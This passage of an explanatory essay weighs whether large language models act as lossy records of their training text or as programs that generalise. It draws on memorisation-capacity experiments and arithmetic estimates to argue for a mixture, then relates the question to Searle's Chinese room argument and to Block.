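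The last of these adapted Morris and colleagues' method and still got less than a quarter of their figure, so capacity depends on the kind of model and on what it has to store. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for one part in 2,000 of its training text, ideally compressed, with no room for anything else. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold about one part in 200 of the same text, or roughly half a million books.

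So the model can't be a full record of its training text, but it has room for the equivalent of half a million books, which could include the passages people quote most often. "Lossy record" is a fair description of the model's size, but it is less helpful for understanding what the model does with a sentence nobody has written before.

### The model as a program that generalises

A judge can easily type such a sentence. A text of 15 trillion tokens has at most 15 trillion places where a sentence could begin, so it contains fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of Miller's twenty-word sentences. Common remarks recur often, but for nearly all the sentences a judge could invent, the training text has no record of what came next, so a program that only counted which words followed which would have to ignore all but the last few words.

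Morris and colleagues tested what models do when real text exceeds their capacity. They had to distinguish memorisation from general skill, because a model may answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" correctly either by recalling the answer or by working it out. They therefore compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 90 bits to encode a passage and the tested model needs 50, they count 40 bits as memorised. If the reference model needs only 30, they count none.

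They trained models on 64-token passages from the web, after removing duplicates. When the training set was small, the models memorised it. As the training set approached the models' capacity, they got worse at predicting new text. Once it exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and got much better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model without room to store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. Similarly, Levesque's table of sums would be too large to store, so a program has to use a method of adding instead.

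They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models continued it exactly. Models trained on very small sets did so for every training passage. As the training sets grew, the rate fell until it almost matched the rate for 10,000 passages outside the training data. An exact continuation by a model trained on a large set was therefore no evidence that the model had stored the passage.

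A further experiment tested whether a model's predictions reveal if a passage was in its training text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and less than one training token per parameter, this worked well, scoring 0.96, where 0.5 means guessing. With seven tokens per parameter, the score fell to 0.55. Current models learn from a hundred tokens or more per parameter.

These results describe the average passage. Famous speeches and standard licences appear many times in ordinary training text, so a model has more chance to memorise them. The method can also undercount memorisation. If the reference model has memorised a famous speech too, the method counts the smaller model's memorisation of it as general knowledge.

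Choi classes language models as systems that know a subject, but the machine that types every message backwards belongs in that class too. His better evidence is that the models succeed on text kept out of their training, which he takes to show that they have learned how to select and order words.

### A mixture that varies with the task

Arithmetic shows why neither description fits everything a model does. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers of up to five digits would just fit, with 10¹⁰ entries of 18 bits, or 1.8 × 10¹¹ bits. A table for numbers of up to six digits would be about 80 times too large. A model that reliably adds random six-digit numbers must therefore be calculating the sums in some way, but we can't tell from correct sums of short numbers whether it calculated or memorized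 them.

Size alone can't settle this, so researchers examine the model's parameters. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) divides them into components by how sharply changing them raises the model's errors. Reciting long passages and reasoning about new cases draw on these components differently, and arithmetic and factual recall fall between the two. Arithmetic needs a new answer each time, but the model may have memorised the rules and the basic sums, as the user of Levesque's Book B memorised a ten-by-ten table.

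Facts are harder to compress than sums. No rule gives the birthplace of a minor poet, so a model has to store it or get it wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates the size of models whose makers keep it secret by testing how many such facts they can reproduce. It cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. But a table of facts differs from a table of conversations, because the model can use a stored birthplace in any number of replies. People who understand a language also have to memorise birthplaces.

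Storing and computing may share parts of a model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had learned wrong answers to some reasoning problems while solving the others correctly. The connections that mattered for solving problems in general appeared to be a subset of those that mattered for recalling the wrong answers, which suggests that the models memorised exceptions by building on their general method. The theory that English past tenses follow a rule with a list of exceptions has the same form.

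On this evidence, large language models are most accurately described as a mixture of storage and computation. This is also the vaguest description, because it allows almost any proportion of the two. It becomes informative only when someone measures the proportion for a given task, as the experiments on random strings and new passages begin to do.

### What a follower of Searle would say

If the model is a lossy record of text, a follower of Searle would say that it repeats the words of people who understood them, and that its parameters don't contain their understanding, just as the paper of a printed book doesn't contain its author's.

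If the model is a program that generalises, Searle's original argument applies unchanged. The man in the room could do the model's multiplications and additions without learning what any symbol stands for. It makes no difference to him whether a programmer wrote the rules or a computer found them by adjusting numbers. A mixture of stored text and general rules doesn't produce understanding in any proportion, because neither part does.

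Turing test results in which judges couldn't tell programs from people in 15 minutes make Searle's starting point, which French and Parberry resisted, far easier to accept. Segersven and Henttonen trace the charge of surface mimicry to Searle and Block, and reply that fluent conversation takes more competence than the charge implies. A follower of Searle can grant that a program has this competence, because Searle argues only that it doesn't understand what it says.

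If Searle's answer is the same whether a model uses a record, a method or a mixture of the two, then no measurement of how the model works could count for or against that answer. Choi complains that Searle can always reply "but that's not real understanding", and that he ends up holding that understanding depends on the particular causal powers of neurons. For a follower of Searle, then, the relevant experiments are on brains. Block, by contrast, thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, which is what the studies of storing and generalising examine.
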